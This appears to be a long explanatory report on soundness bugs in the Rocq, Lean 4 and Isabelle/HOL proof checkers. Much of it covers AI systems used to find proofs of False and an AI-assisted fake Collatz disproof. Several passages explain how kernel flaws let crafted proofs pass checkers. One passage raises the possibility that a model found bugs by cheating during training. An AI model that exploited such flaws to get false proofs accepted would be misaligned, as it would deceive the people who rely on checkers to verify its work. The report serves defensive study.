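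### Seventy-two hours with Claude Opus 4.6

By early 2026 AI systems could write difficult Rocq proofs. *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* (Stérin, February 2026) describes tests of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that Stérin ran with Yannick Forster. One test used an existing Rocq proof about BB(4), a busy beaver number that measures how long a four-state Turing machine can run before it stops. The model proved 258 of the 260 lemmas with no human input beyond the prompt, and 70% of its proofs were shorter than the originals.

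In March, Tristan Stérin used the same model to test the proof checkers themselves. With hints from experts, it produced seven proofs of `False` in Rocq in about 72 hours. Historically, people had found about one a year.

That comparison probably overstates the model's advantage, because the historical rate was already out of date. Rocq 9.1 had fixed five inconsistencies the previous September, six months after version 9.0, although one of them needed an extra axiom. The model's rate of seven in three days is still much faster.

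Two VulnCheck advisories give some idea of what such a search can find. *Rocq Prover 8.20 before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Non-Terminating Fixpoint* credits Stérin and Jonathan Brossard, of the firm MOABI, with finding the fault in which the guard checker ignored calls between helper functions. *Rocq Prover before 9.2.0 Guard Checker Accepts Fixpoint* credits them with finding another, in which a recursive function passes itself as an argument to a second function. The second function can then call the first on a value that is not a piece of the first function's original argument. The guard checker caught such calls when the second function was an ordinary definition, because it expanded the definition, but missed them when the second function was itself recursive.

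The result is a type that is equal to its own negation by definition, much like the sentence "this sentence is false." Assuming the statement leads to a contradiction, so its negation holds, but the negation is the statement itself. Both faults are presumably among the seven. The developers fixed them quickly, in version 9.2.0, which Rocq Prover's *Release of Rocq 9.2.0* (2026) announced on 30 March.

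The experiment also covered Lean's checkers, but the model got unequal hints for each system, so the number of bugs it found in each is weak evidence of which is safer. The hints also make it hard to know how much the model would have found without experts. There may be more than seven serious bugs, since experts later exploited some that had at first seemed harmless. Showing that a kernel bug is harmless requires proving that nobody can build a contradiction from it, which is much harder than trying to build one and failing.

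The search did not find all of the guard checker's bugs either. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover through 9.2.0 Guard Checker Trusts Corrupted Recursive Tree After Transport* describes another, and credits two people, including Yann Leray, who wrote the nested-fixpoint fix in 9.2.0. The guard checker records which parts of a type are recursive. A function can change this record by using a proof that two types are equal, and the checker relied on the changed record for a second function without verifying it. The resulting proof of `False` needs two extra axioms, but they are consistent with Rocq's logic, so the inconsistency comes from the guard checker. When VulnCheck published the advisory, the developers had not yet merged a proposed fix.

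### Why the list is so long

One explanation for the periodic news of unsoundness in Rocq, given by Carneiro, is that its kernel has many interacting features. He writes that Lean's designers wanted a leaner kernel partly for this reason. The list supports his explanation, since 34 of its 56 entries concern the guard checker, the module system or the two fast evaluators, none of which has a counterpart in Lean's kernel.

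Several other entries come from features that interact badly. In 2014, for example, the developers added primitive projections, a more efficient way to read the fields of a record. These records could then be recursive, but nobody had updated the guard checker to handle this, and the resulting bug remained until March 2016. *Touring the MetaCoq Project* defends the overall design, arguing that Coq has a clearly delimited kernel and that the errors are in its implementation. This is compatible with Carneiro's explanation, since adding features also adds code that can contain errors.

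Rocq may also look worse because its developers are more open about bugs. They list bugs that never reached a release, bugs that need a hand-crafted file, and bugs that they doubt anyone can exploit. If they listed only bugs with a working proof of `False`, the record would be shorter for the same kernel. Carneiro links to this list as his evidence that Coq is unsound.

But most entries on the list are real faults in released versions, so openness cannot explain them. The record is also less open in some places than in others. The 9.2.0 changelog describes the nested-fixpoint repair as a fix to "the detection and treatment of uniform arguments of nested fixpoints" and does not mention that the fault allowed a proof of `False`, so a search of the release notes for "inconsistency" would miss it.

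The third explanation, scrutiny, is well supported as an account of when bugs are found. Four people who work on Rocq's code, Gaëtan Gilbert, Maxime Dénès, Pierre-Marie Pédrot and Guillaume Melquiond, found 37 of the 56 bugs, alone or with others. Gilbert had a part in 13 of those. The number of known bugs therefore depends heavily on how a few experts spend their time.

Coq could in principle have lost universe constraints since 2006. After Gilbert noticed the problem, Pédrot, Matthieu Sozeau, Herbelin and Jason Gross found several ways to exploit it in different versions. The developers fixed it in August 2019, but by November Gilbert had found another way to cause the same kind of fault.

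Stérin's experiment is even stronger evidence. The model found seven proofs of `False` in three days in March 2026 because someone had it look for them, not because the kernel had suddenly become worse. But the bugs were already there, so the search doesn't explain why there were so many. Finding out whether Rocq has more bugs than another proof assistant would require searching both equally hard, with equally good hints.

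## The failure record of Lean

Lean's record is much shorter than Rocq's, and most of it comes from a single month. Lean 3 had no known kernel soundness bugs, and people reported bugs in the Lean 4 kernel only occasionally before 2026. Between 22 July and 21 August 2026, the Lean developers released fixes for seven kernel soundness bugs, each of which people had found or exploited using AI.

### Lean 4 before the summer of 2026

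Lean 3 has no known soundness bugs, but this is slightly weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because Lean 3 went out of use before AI systems could search a kernel for faults. Lean 4's kernel had a soundness bug in its built-in arithmetic on large numbers, discovered in 2022. Carneiro found further faults in the kernel while writing lean4lean.

A fault from October 2023 involved compiled code. Carneiro (2023) posted a proof of `False` with an empty axiom list in *soundness bug*, a thread on Lean's chat forum. At the time, the kernel could settle a yes-or-no computation by running compiled code, which is how `native_decide` works. Carneiro wrote a function that reads a random byte from the operating system and returns true or false depending on the byte. The proof claimed both that the function returns false and that it returns true, and the kernel ran the function separately for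 each claim. Both claims passed in about one attempt in four.

Anyone who uses `native_decide` accepts the risk that compiled code behaves incorrectly. The problem was that the axiom list did not show that this proof used compiled code. Carneiro suggested making the evaluation function an axiom so that it would appear in the list.

In January 2026 James Hanson got Lean to accept a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem only a few lines long. As Hanson (2026) explains in *SafeVerify-passing kernel soundness exploit*, a metaprogram created a piece of memory that Lean treated as a natural number, although no legitimate operation could have produced it, and passed it to the kernel. The kernel's fast arithmetic then computed that this number was neither greater than a certain bound nor less than or equal to it, and Fermat's Last Theorem followed from the contradiction. The proof's axiom list contained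 only propositional extensionality, one of Lean's three standard axioms.

The false proof passed lean4checker and SafeVerify, a tool that compares a submitted proof with the statement it is supposed to prove. SafeVerify's author changed the tool within six hours to detect such proofs. The false proof did not pass comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking possibly dishonest proofs. Comparator writes the proof out as text and reads it back in, which turned the damaged number into an ordinary one.

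Henrik Böving, who works on comparator, argued in the same thread that a kernel cannot protect itself against a hostile program that shares its memory. In his view, everyday Lean is designed for honest users and takes shortcuts for speed, and a dishonest user can break it in ways that are probably impossible to fix. He suspected that someone with enough skill could do the same to Rocq's kernel.

His argument suggests that a kernel bug is more serious if it still works after someone exports the proof and checks it elsewhere, because it then defeats the precaution that Lean's developers recommend. A bug that only works while a hostile metaprogram runs in the same process as the kernel gives an attacker little, since such a program can make Lean accept a false proof without it.

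### Seven soundness bugs in a month

The table gives the date of the first release that contained each fix. It leaves out faults outside the kernel, such as the overflow in Lean's memory management and the string-slicing fault that Trail of Bits reported.

| Fix | Released | Finder | AI system | Missing check | Can an exported proof exploit it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| #14498 | 22 July | Patrick Hulin | GPT-5.6 Sol | The kernel allowed leftover variables in the values of opaque constants | No |
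| #14577 | 28 July | Ramana Kumar | Unnamed | The kernel did not check arguments for unused parameters of nested types | Yes |
| #14609 | 10 August | Daniel Selsam, OpenAI | An OpenAI system specialised in cybersecurity | An unspecified fault in the module system | No |
| #14613 | 10 August | Selsam | Same | The kernel did not recognise some universe levels that can simplify to `Prop` | Yes |
| #14616 | 10 August | Selsam | Same | User-chosen names could clash with the kernel's internal names | No |
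| #14806 | 21 August | Selsam | OpenAI's internal models | The kernel chained earlier answers of an equality test that is not transitive | Probably |
| #14807 | 21 August | Selsam | OpenAI's internal models | The kernel assumed that a term was not a proposition if the term's type would not reduce | Apparently yes |

For the first five bugs, the answers in the last column come from the release notes for Lean 4.33.0 (2026), which state whether each bug affects users of comparator. The evidence for the last two is indirect and comes from nanoda, an external checker that works on exported proofs. Nanoda accepted the false proof that exploited #14807. It rejected two that exploited #14806, which suggests that those proofs could be exported too.

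The bug Hulin found involved free variables. While the kernel checks a proof, it uses a free variable to stand for something the proof has temporarily assumed, such as an arbitrary number n. The variable has no meaning once that part of the proof is over, so a finished declaration must not contain any free variables. The kernel enforced this for definitions and theorems but not for opaque constants, whose values it hides from later proofs. According to Lean's release notes for version 4.32.1 (2026), exploiting the bug required running a malicious metaprogram in the same process as the kernel, where more direct ways of cheating were already available.

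### How an unused parameter escaped the kernel

The next bug was more serious, and it made possible the false disproof of a famous conjecture. It was in the kernel's handling of nested inductive types, which are types that appear inside another type in their own definition. Breitner (2024), in *nested inductives in the kernel*, uses trees as an example:

```
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
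```

A tree here is a node with a list of smaller trees below it, so `Tree` appears inside `List`. Breitner read the kernel's source code to find out how it deals with this. The kernel makes a temporary copy of `List`, here called `TreeList`, that can only hold trees, and defines the two types together:

```
mutual
inductive Tree where
  | node : TreeList → Tree
inductive TreeList where
  | empty : TreeList
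  | add   : Tree → TreeList → TreeList
end
```

The kernel checks this simpler declaration and generates the recursors from it. It then changes `TreeList` back to `List Tree` everywhere, so users never see the copy.

This works well for lists, but some types have a parameter that none of their constructors use:

```
inductive Tagged (tag : Nat) (α : Type) where
  | item : α → Tagged tag α
```

`Tagged` takes a number and a type, but its constructor stores only an element of the type. Such an unused parameter is known as a phantom parameter. Suppose that someone declares a new kind of tree whose nodes contain `Tagged t Tree`, where t ought to be a number:

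1. The kernel makes a copy of `Tagged` that can only hold trees. The copy's constructor takes a tree, so t does not appear anywhere in it.
2. The kernel checks the copy and finds nothing wrong with it, but it has not checked t.
3. The kernel changes the copy back to `Tagged t Tree`. The accepted declaration now contains t again, still unchecked.
4. If t is an expression that breaks the typing rules, the kernel has let it into its table of accepted declarations. From there an attacker could work towards a proof of `False`.

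Since the fix, the kernel also checks these arguments. Ordinary source code could not trigger the bug, because the elaborator checks t before the declaration reaches the kernel. However, a metaprogram can skip the elaborator and pass the declaration directly to the kernel. The flaw is then in the declaration itself, so exporting the proof does not remove it. VulnCheck's *Lean 4 Kernel Type Checking Bypass via Mismatched Structure Projections* lists every version of Lean 4 before 4.32.2 as affected, so the check had probably been missing for years.

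### The Collatz "disproof"

The Collatz conjecture is that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. Extensive searches have never found a counterexample.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the conjecture. It contained no `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, and its axiom list showed nothing suspicious. Both the official kernel and a week-old version of Chris Bailey's nanoda accepted it.

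Kumar does not seem to have meant to deceive anyone for long. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a September 2026 post by two formal-methods specialists, describes the disproof as a cheeky part of his company's launch. The company uses Candle, a proof checker that Kumar helped write and that has a machine-checked correctness proof. The post also notes that everyone who reviewed the disproof, including Claude, could tell that it was cheating.

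On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported the bug. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, gives the developers' account in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026). The developers posted a fix one hour after the report, Breitner reviewed it and suggested improvements, and version 4.32.2 came out the same day.

Most observers were surprised that nanoda also accepted Kumar's proof, because it and the official kernel share no code. The proof exploited two unrelated bugs, one in each checker. The argument that the official kernel failed to check was a projection, an expression that reads one field of a structure, such as the first half of a pair. A projection includes the name of the structure type it is meant for. Nanoda checked the argument but not this name, so it accepted a projection it should have rejected.

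Jeremy Chen had already reported the bug in nanoda, and Bailey's project had fixed it a week before Gopinathan's report, so an up-to-date copy of nanoda would have rejected the disproof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence, but could not rule out that the AI had seen Chen's report. If it had, it needed to find only one new bug and combine it with a published one, which is easier than finding two. Breitner suggested instead that both bugs were found at the same time because models strong enough to find them had just become available.

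In *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, Brossard (2026) warned a security mailing list on 2 August that no stable release contained the fix. This was wrong, because version 4.32.2 contained it and Lean's release notes for that version (2026) are dated five days earlier. Brossard also built a demonstration that proved 0 = 1 with the kernel's strictest setting, and the official kernel still accepted the proof when he replayed it. He noted that the Lean project had no security policy and no private channel for reporting vulnerabilities.

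De Moura classed the bug as a mistake in the implementation, not a flaw in Lean's theory. He also concluded that checking with an independent kernel still works, since the false proof needed a separate bug in each program, but that users must keep both programs up to date. This seems right in this case, although a later false proof passed nanoda, and no similar coincidence of unrelated bugs is known to explain it.

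Some people proposed removing or restricting metaprogramming so that nobody could send such a declaration to the kernel, but de Moura rejected this. An attacker can also bypass the elaborator by writing Lean's compiled proof files directly or modifying memory, so the kernel has to reject bad declarations by itself. According to Brossard, de Moura also said, "This is going to keep happening."

### OpenAI's search for further bugs

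By the time de Moura published his postmortem on 1 August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had found more mistakes in the kernel, using an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. These mistakes led to six fixes. Three fixed the soundness bugs that the table lists under 10 August. A fourth, #14607, added more checks for free variables and fixed a possible soundness bug. The other two did not fix any known soundness bug, and one of them affected only definitions that Lean already marks as partial or unsafe.

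One of the three, #14616, came from the same copying procedure as the Collatz bug. The kernel gives each temporary type an internal name containing `_nested`, and users could choose a name that clashed with it. The kernel now rejects such names. This kind of clash does not persist after export, whereas the bug behind #14613 does.

That bug concerned `Prop`, the universe of statements. A universe level can be an expression with variables, and some of these expressions simplify to `Prop` for certain values of the variables. The kernel failed to detect some of them. It must detect them because Lean restricts what a proof may do with an element of a type in `Prop`. The reason for this restriction also matters for a later bug, and the section on that bug explains it.

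All the faults in this first batch required a metaprogram, and nanoda caught them all. Selsam then used OpenAI's internal models to find three more bugs that allowed a proof of `False`, which the developers fixed on 21 August. Two were in the kernel, and the third was the overflow in Lean's memory management.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* raises the possibility that OpenAI found some of these bugs by accident, when a model cheated during training. The developers' accounts point to a deliberate search. De Moura describes Selsam as assisting the developers, and the Lean Language Reference attributes the three later bugs to adversarial testing with AI.

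### Chaining the answers of an equality test

The kernel tests for definitional equality constantly, so it caches earlier results to save time. Until August 2026, it did this by grouping expressions that had matched. If A matched B and B matched C, it put all three in the same group and could then treat A and C as a match without testing them.

This would be fine if the test were transitive, but Lean's is not. The answer to a question could therefore change, depending on which other questions came before it:

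1. The kernel compares A with C, and the test fails.
2. It compares A with B and then B with C. Both tests succeed, so all three expressions end up in one group.
3. It compares A with C again. They are now in the same group, so the answer is yes.

The second answer is correct, since A does equal C if the first two equalities hold. But the kernel sometimes performs two tasks whose results must be consistent, and they may not be if the answer changes between the tasks. For example, when the kernel generates a recursor, it has to produce both the recursor's type and its computation rules, and a specially constructed input could make the two disagree.

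Induction on the natural numbers gives an idea of the damage. To prove a statement P for every number, a user supplies a proof for zero and a function `step` for going from n to n + 1:

```
step : (n : Nat) → P n → P (n + 1)
```

The function `step` takes a number n and a proof of `P n`, which is the induction hypothesis. The correct rule computes the proof at n + 1 by applying `step` to n and the proof already computed for n. If the rule left out the induction hypothesis and returned just `step n`, the kernel would treat a proof that `P n` implies `P (n + 1)` as a proof of `P (n + 1)` itself.

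The Lean Language Reference's notes for version 4.33.1 give a missing induction hypothesis as an example of how a recursor's type and rule can disagree. After Selsam reported the bug, an OpenAI agent produced two different proofs of `False` from it. The kernel now stores a result only for the exact pair of expressions it compared, so the order in which it makes comparisons no longer matters.

This bug qualifies the documentation's view that failures of transitivity do not affect soundness. The failures were harmless on their own but became dangerous when another part of the kernel relied on transitivity.

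### A type that would not reduce

The other kernel bug that OpenAI's models found in August involved proof irrelevance, the rule that any two proofs of the same statement are equal. Lean uses this rule because mathematicians rarely care which proof of a theorem they have. However, it makes it unsafe to extract data from a proof. For example:

1. One way to prove that an even number exists is to give the number 2. Another is to give the number 4.
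2. Both are proofs of the same statement, so Lean treats them as equal.
3. If a function could read the number out of a proof, it would return 2 for the first proof and 4 for the second.
4. Equal inputs must give equal outputs, so 2 would equal 4.

To guard against this, the kernel checks whether a structure is a proposition when an expression reads one of its fields. If it is, the expression may only read fields that are proofs.

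The kernel checks whether something is a proposition by computing its type and simplifying that type as far as necessary. It is a proposition if the result is `Prop`, but not if the result is another universe, such as `Type`. The code did not handle the case where the computation gets stuck before it reaches any universe. The kernel should have rejected such an expression as malformed, but it treated the structure as a non-proposition and skipped the guard. An attacker could then read data out of something that Lean elsewhere treated as a proof, and derive `False`.

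The kernel now stops with an error if the simplified type isn't a universe. The developers had to make this repair twice (#14843), because the code for inductive types contained its own copy of the faulty test.

Nanoda also accepted this false proof. This is more worrying than its failure in the Collatz case, which depended on an outdated version of nanoda and a second, unrelated bug. The developers believed that lean4lean was unaffected.

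### Hardening the kernel

Along with these repairs, the developers added checks to catch mistakes that nobody had found yet. The most far-reaching is probably #14808. Previously, the kernel generated the recursor for an inductive type and added it to the table of accepted declarations without checking it, on the assumption that the code generating it was correct. The kernel now checks the recursor's type and checks that each computation rule returns a result of the recursor's declared return type.

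The second part is necessary because a rule that leaves out the induction hypothesis still produces a legitimate function, so the error is caught only by checking that the result has the right type, not just that it has some type. This would presumably have stopped the false proofs based on chained equality answers even if the chaining had remained.

Another addition, #14582, followed from a related case that Arthur Adjedj raised after the Collatz bug. Wherever a type appears inside its own declaration, it must now have the same parameters and universe levels as in the declaration's first line. The elaborator already enforced this, so the change only affects declarations that a metaprogram sends directly to the kernel. Four smaller changes in version 4.33.0 make the kernel check more of its own assumptions. For example, it now checks the names in two projections when it compares them.

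These checks should barely affect honest users. For example, the recursor check only rejects declarations that were already malformed. The developers also added the Collatz exploit to the Kernel Arena, a public collection of tests for Lean kernels, so that anyone writing a new kernel can test for the same mistake.

In October, de Moura (2026) introduced the `lake check` command in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. The command exports a project and re-checks it inside a sandbox. An optional mode runs additional kernels and a version of the official kernel that stops when it detects memory corruption, instead of continuing with a wrong answer. Meanwhile, Adjedj was carrying out a plan to renovate the official kernel and working on simpler ones.

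### Why Lean's smaller kernel still had these bugs

Lean's kernel lacks the features behind most of Rocq's bugs. The remaining difficulty is mostly in inductive types and the special treatment of propositions, since five of the seven bugs of 2026 involve one or the other. That count includes the bug in chained equality answers, which the known false proofs exploited through a recursor.

*Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* calls inductive types, especially nested ones, a vulnerable spot. One of its two authors wishes Lean had a complete mathematical specification, so that its type theory was not just whatever the kernel accepts. Without one, a developer who changes the code for nested types can't check it against a full set of written rules. Rocq's guard checker has the same problem. As of August, lean4lean's correctness proof did not yet cover inductive types. De Moura thought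 finishing this part would have exposed the Collatz bug, since lean4lean had copied the official kernel's approach and contained the same mistake.

Paulson (2026) blames the design more broadly in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, arguing that only logics that store proofs as objects seem to need so much in the kernel. In systems such as HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL, code outside the kernel constructs inductive types from more basic principles, and the kernel checks each step. A mistake in that code normally makes the construction fail, whereas the same mistake in Lean's kernel can allow a false theorem to be proved.

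This explains the location of the bugs better than their timing. Lean had seven fixes in a month, after years with few reports, mainly because people and AI systems suddenly searched harder, as with the seven proofs of `False` in Rocq that March. All seven Lean bugs required a deliberately constructed input, so they give little reason to doubt a proof written in ordinary Lean before the fixes. They matter much more for a proof from an AI that can write its own metaprograms and benefits when the kernel accepts the result. A smaller kernel does not guarantee soundness either, and Paulson concedes that people have found soundness bugs in Isabelle too.

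## The failure record of Isabelle and the other HOL systems

The best-documented soundness bug in Isabelle was in its treatment of definitions. Ondřej Kunčar and Andrei Popescu discovered it in 2014, and Isabelle2016 was the first version to fix it. *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL* (Kunčar and Popescu, 2019) shows how a few short definitions led to a proof of `False`, and proves that definitions meeting two conditions cannot do this.

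### A type that depends on its own size

Users of HOL systems extend the logic with two kinds of definition. A constant definition gives a name to an existing expression. A type definition makes a new type from some elements of an existing type, and the user must prove that at least one such element exists. Both are harmless in the original HOL logic because a definition cannot refer to itself, directly or through other definitions.

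Isabelle adds overloading, which lets one constant have a separate definition for each type. The symbol ≤, for example, can mean one thing for numbers and another for sets. Users can declare ≤ first and define it for particular types later, and other definitions can mention it in the meantime. This is very useful. Red-black trees are a kind of sorted search tree, so their type depends on ≤, and a library author wants to define that type once, before anyone knows what data people will store in the trees. But the delay between declaring a constant and defining it also made the following possible:

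1. A user declares a constant c and leaves its type open, so that c can later have a different meaning for each type.
2. The user defines a type T whose elements are `True` and the truth value c. If c is true, these are the same element and T has one element. If c is false, T has two.
3. The user then defines the truth value c to mean "T has two different elements".
4. If c is true, T has only one element, so c is false. If c is false, T has two elements, so c is true.

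Either way there is a contradiction, and Isabelle accepted a proof of `False` based on it that was only a few lines long.

Isabelle did check for circular definitions, by keeping a graph of which constants depended on which others and rejecting cycles. But the graph contained only constants, so the check missed the cycle from c to the type T and back to c. The definition of c mentions T but no other overloaded constant, so the graph showed no dependencies for c.

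Developers had already strengthened this check once. In 1997 Makarius Wenzel proved that overloaded constant definitions are safe under certain conditions, but he did not consider type definitions. Years later Steven Obua found that Isabelle hardly checked overloaded definitions at all. Isabelle2005 accepted two definitions, one making c of a list the negation of c of the pair (tail, head), and the other making c of such a pair equal to c of the list rebuilt from it. For a list with one entry, c was therefore its own negation. Wenzel added a proper check in Isabelle2007, and this was the check that overlooked type definitions. It also had an unrelated fault, also found in 2014, that allowed a contradiction without type definitions.

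### The repair and the consistency theorem

The repair was small. According to Kunčar and Popescu's notes on the patch, also titled *A Consistent Foundation for Isabelle/HOL*, each node in the graph is now labeled as a constant or a type, and the rest of the data structure's logic is unchanged. Kunčar also corrected the cycle-detection algorithm and proved the new version correct.

It was harder to show that no further gaps remained. In Kunčar and Popescu's theorem, a constant or type depends on whatever its definition mentions, apart from built-in items such as equality and the type of truth values. A set of definitions cannot lead to a proof of `False` if it meets two conditions:

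- **No two definitions overlap.** Suppose a user defines c to be false for every pair whose second entry is a truth value, and true for every pair whose first entry is a truth value. The two definitions disagree about pairs of truth values.
- **Every chain of dependencies comes to an end.** This excludes cycles, and also chains that never repeat. For example, c for numbers could depend on c for lists of numbers, which depends on c for lists of lists of numbers, and so on forever.

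Wenzel and Obua had believed something similar, but they had neither the right notion of dependency nor a proof. Kunčar and Popescu's proof gives each type and constant a meaning in set theory, starting with those that depend on nothing. The standard method for HOL treats a type as a set. This does not work with overloading, because the same set can represent either lists or numbers, and the definition of a constant depends on which it represents. Kunčar and Popescu therefore keep track of the types' names and interpret only types that contain no variables. They treat a statement with type variables as true if all its instances without type variables are true.

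Makarius pointed out that the theorem covers only definitions, so it does not apply if a user also adds axioms. Other researchers who produced a machine-checked consistency proof for this logic found two fixable errors in how Kunčar and Popescu's original proof treated variable names and substitution.

### Whether it was a kernel bug

In September 2015 Ramana Kumar, who later published the Collatz "disproof", told the Isabelle mailing list that he had shown colleagues a proof of `False` in Isabelle2015 that used no added axioms and produced no warnings. Makarius replied that this was a confusion. Isabelle's manual had long described type definitions as "axiomatic", which meant that users were responsible for avoiding nonsense. In his view, Isabelle's inference kernel had no notion of definitions, unlike the kernel of HOL88, an early HOL system, which did check them. He therefore considered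 the proposed patch a new feature, not a correction.

Tobias Nipkow, the main author of the first Isabelle/HOL, disagreed. He wrote that nobody wanted or needed circular definitions, that code to reject them had been available for a year, and that certification agencies were now worried. Makarius adopted the check soon afterwards. Peter Lammich, another user, thanked Makarius and said that he and many others had assumed Isabelle already had this feature.

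The argument resumed in 2016, when Paulson objected to the word "inconsistency" because it suggested incorrect reasoning, whereas Isabelle had only failed to reject a circular definition that a "very devious user" might write. Kunčar answered that adding a definition is a step of inference, so if the definition allows a proof of `False`, the system is inconsistent. Popescu added that nobody does serious work without definitions, so consistent rules of deduction are pointless unless the definitions are consistent too.

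They agreed on the technical facts but disagreed about what counts as an axiom. Isabelle had a soundness bug if definitions are supposed to be safe, but not if every type definition is an axiom, because then `False` really did follow from the axioms. Kunčar's view, that definitions should be safe, is more useful to someone who receives a proof from a stranger or an AI, because the file appeared to contain only definitions and deductions, and Isabelle gave no warning. Kubota, a logician who joined the discussion later, argued that tricks which exploit the programming language are easy to identify in a proof script, while a flaw in the logic's definitions is a different kind of problem. But Mark Adams had already warned that an attacker can disguise such tricks by having a program write the suspicious code to a file and then load it.

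Paulson's distinction is more helpful for honest users. He contrasted a circular definition like this, which a person is unlikely to write by accident, with bugs in PVS that "even the most careful user could not escape".

PVS is a proof assistant from SRI International. It has no small kernel that checks every proof, so a fault in one of its many proof procedures can produce a false theorem during ordinary work. Kunčar and Popescu describe the proofs of `False` in early versions as folklore. This fits Paulson's recollection, but it is weak evidence of how often PVS failed, because none of the three gives a count.

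### Variable names and other faults in HOL systems

In *Towards self-verification of HOL Light*, John Harrison, who wrote HOL Light, divides past errors in HOL systems into mistakes in the logic and mistakes in the code. The mistake in the logic that he describes is that early versions of HOL let the right-hand side of a constant definition contain a type variable that did not appear in the constant's own type.

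Suppose a user defines c to mean "the type α is infinite". The constant c is a truth value, and its type does not mention α. This leads to a contradiction, because c is true when α is the natural numbers and false when α is the truth values. The HOL systems now reject such definitions.

Almost all the implementation bugs that Harrison knew of, in HOL Light and its relatives, involved renaming variables. HOL identifies a variable by its name and its type together, so a truth value called x and an element of α called x are different variables. Consider this theorem, in which `λx:bool.` begins a function that takes a truth value x:

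```
(λx:bool. x:α) b = x:α
```

The function ignores its input and returns the other x, the one of type α. Applying the function to any truth value b therefore gives that other x, and the theorem is correct. HOL lets users replace α with any type. If the kernel replaced α with `bool` and did nothing else, it would produce this:

```
(λx:bool. x:bool) b = x:bool
```

The function now returns its input, so the left side equals b. The theorem has become the claim that any two truth values b and x are equal, which implies that true equals false. To prevent this, the kernel must rename the function's own variable before making the replacement. When HOL Light's code detects a clash, it stops, goes back to the function that caused it, chooses a new name and tries again. Harrison calls this the most complicated part of the replacement procedure, so errors in similar procedures are unsurprising.

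Harrison also mentions at least one announcement that a theorem prover had solved an open problem, a result that people later traced to a bug in the prover. He doesn't name the prover.

In the 2015 mailing-list thread, Adams described another fault in HOL Light's kernel. When a user defines a new type, the kernel counts type variables with a machine integer, which can overflow. On a 32-bit system this takes about a billion variables, and the kernel would then return a wrong theorem. Adams thought this almost impossible to trigger in practice. That seems right, since a list that long would not fit in a 32-bit machine's memory, and the limit on a 64-bit machine is about four billion times higher. The overflow in Lean's memory management was exploitable because Lean used a 32-bit count on machines with far more memory. Adams's own system, HOL Zero, avoids the problem by using integers of unlimited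 size, which takes 14 lines of code. It also copies strings at the kernel boundary so that users can't overwrite the names in a theorem. Adams offered $100 for a way around HOL Zero's protections.

The programming language and its environment can cause other problems. Makarius noted that interrupts or multiple threads can disrupt the internal state of HOL4, whose code is written to do one thing at a time. Isabelle is designed to check proofs in parallel, but in one Isabelle fault described in a Hacker News discussion, threads continued on the assumption that a stuck proof would succeed. A commenter replied that an automated build of the project's files would catch this.

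### Reports from 2025 and 2026

Isabelle's most notable recent failure was in its build tool. The command `isabelle build`, which people use to check a whole project, normally rejects any file that contains `sorry`, a placeholder for a missing proof. Isabelle2025-1, released on 17 December 2025, accepted such files by default. Makarius (2026), in *Isabelle2025-2 supersedes Isabelle2025-1*, traced this to an unrelated option for displaying results, which made the program treat each build as an interactive session, where `sorry` is allowed. He announced a corrected version on 19 January 2026.

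The kernel was not at fault, and a text search for `sorry` would usually have found the gap. But an automated system that accepted every project that built successfully would have accepted unfinished proofs for a month. For AI-written proofs, this may have been a more practical risk than the circular definition, because exploiting it took no ingenuity.

In December 2025, according to Makarius's notes on the Isabelle2025-1 release candidates, the developers repaired what he calls a serious problem in Poly/ML, the system that runs Isabelle. Shifting a large binary number to the right could go wrong. This mattered for programs that Isabelle/HOL generates in Standard ML, so it could affect a proof that relies on running such a program. *Release Candidates for Isabelle2026* (Makarius, 2026) lists minor improvements of "kernel integrity" in a release candidate from September 2026, but does not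 describe them or report a proof of `False`.

There was also little discussion of soundness on the Isabelle developers' mailing list in July 2026, the month of the Collatz "disproof". *Printing of dummy terms in syntax translations* (Stevens, 2026), for example, is about a printing problem in which Isabelle sometimes displayed an expression in a form it could not read back in.

Nobody seems to have published an AI-assisted search of Isabelle or HOL Light on the scale of Stérin's work on Rocq or OpenAI's on Lean. The absence of new kernel bugs in 2026 mostly reflects this lack of reported searches, so it is only weak evidence that HOL kernels are safer.

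### Paulson's case for keeping inductive types out of the kernel

After the Collatz "disproof", Paulson argued that developers should construct inductive types and recursive functions outside the kernel. He acknowledged that Isabelle could still have soundness bugs, writing that for all he knew, "a new and monstrous bug will be discovered tomorrow".

The natural numbers show how such a construction works:

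1. One of HOL's axioms provides an infinite type. More precisely, there is a function from the type to itself that never sends two elements to the same place and that misses at least one element.
2. Call one of the missed elements zero, and call the function "successor".
3. Take the smallest set that contains zero and also contains the successor of each of its elements. A type definition turns this set into a new type, the natural numbers.
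4. Induction is now a theorem and needs no new rule. If a property holds for zero and passes from each number to its successor, the numbers that have it form a set of the kind described in step 3, and the smallest such set must lie inside it.

The kernel needs only the axiom and the general rule for type definitions. Popescu notes that all of Isabelle/HOL's datatypes, along with its integers, rationals and reals, are ultimately type definitions.

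Recursive functions can work similarly. A program outside the kernel can construct the set of a function's input-output pairs and then prove that each input has exactly one output. This proof would fail for Section 3's function `inf`, which calls itself on the same argument, because the smallest set of pairs that follows its rules contains no output for 1. The kernel therefore needs no guard checker to prevent the contradiction.

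Lean's history gives this argument some support. Lean 3 translated nested inductive types into simpler ones outside its kernel, and it has no known soundness bugs. Lean 4 handles nested types in the kernel, and two of the seven bugs its developers fixed in the summer of 2026 were in that code. Adjedj (2024) and other Lean users discussed returning to such translations two years before the Collatz bug, and the main objection was performance.

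This example also suggests that proof objects do not in themselves require a large kernel, so Paulson is not quite right to link the two. Lean 3 had proof objects and still kept nested types out of its kernel. HOL Light can export logs of its proofs for Isabelle/HOL to check, and its kernel remained small. However, developers of systems that store proofs often want other features that do need a large kernel.

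#### Computation inside the kernel

In a reply to Paulson on Hacker News, a commenter explained that the only computation HOL Light's kernel can do is little more than applying a function to its own variable. Code outside the kernel must build longer calculations from individual steps of equality reasoning. The kernels of Lean and Rocq evaluate recursive functions directly, so they must also ensure that those functions terminate.

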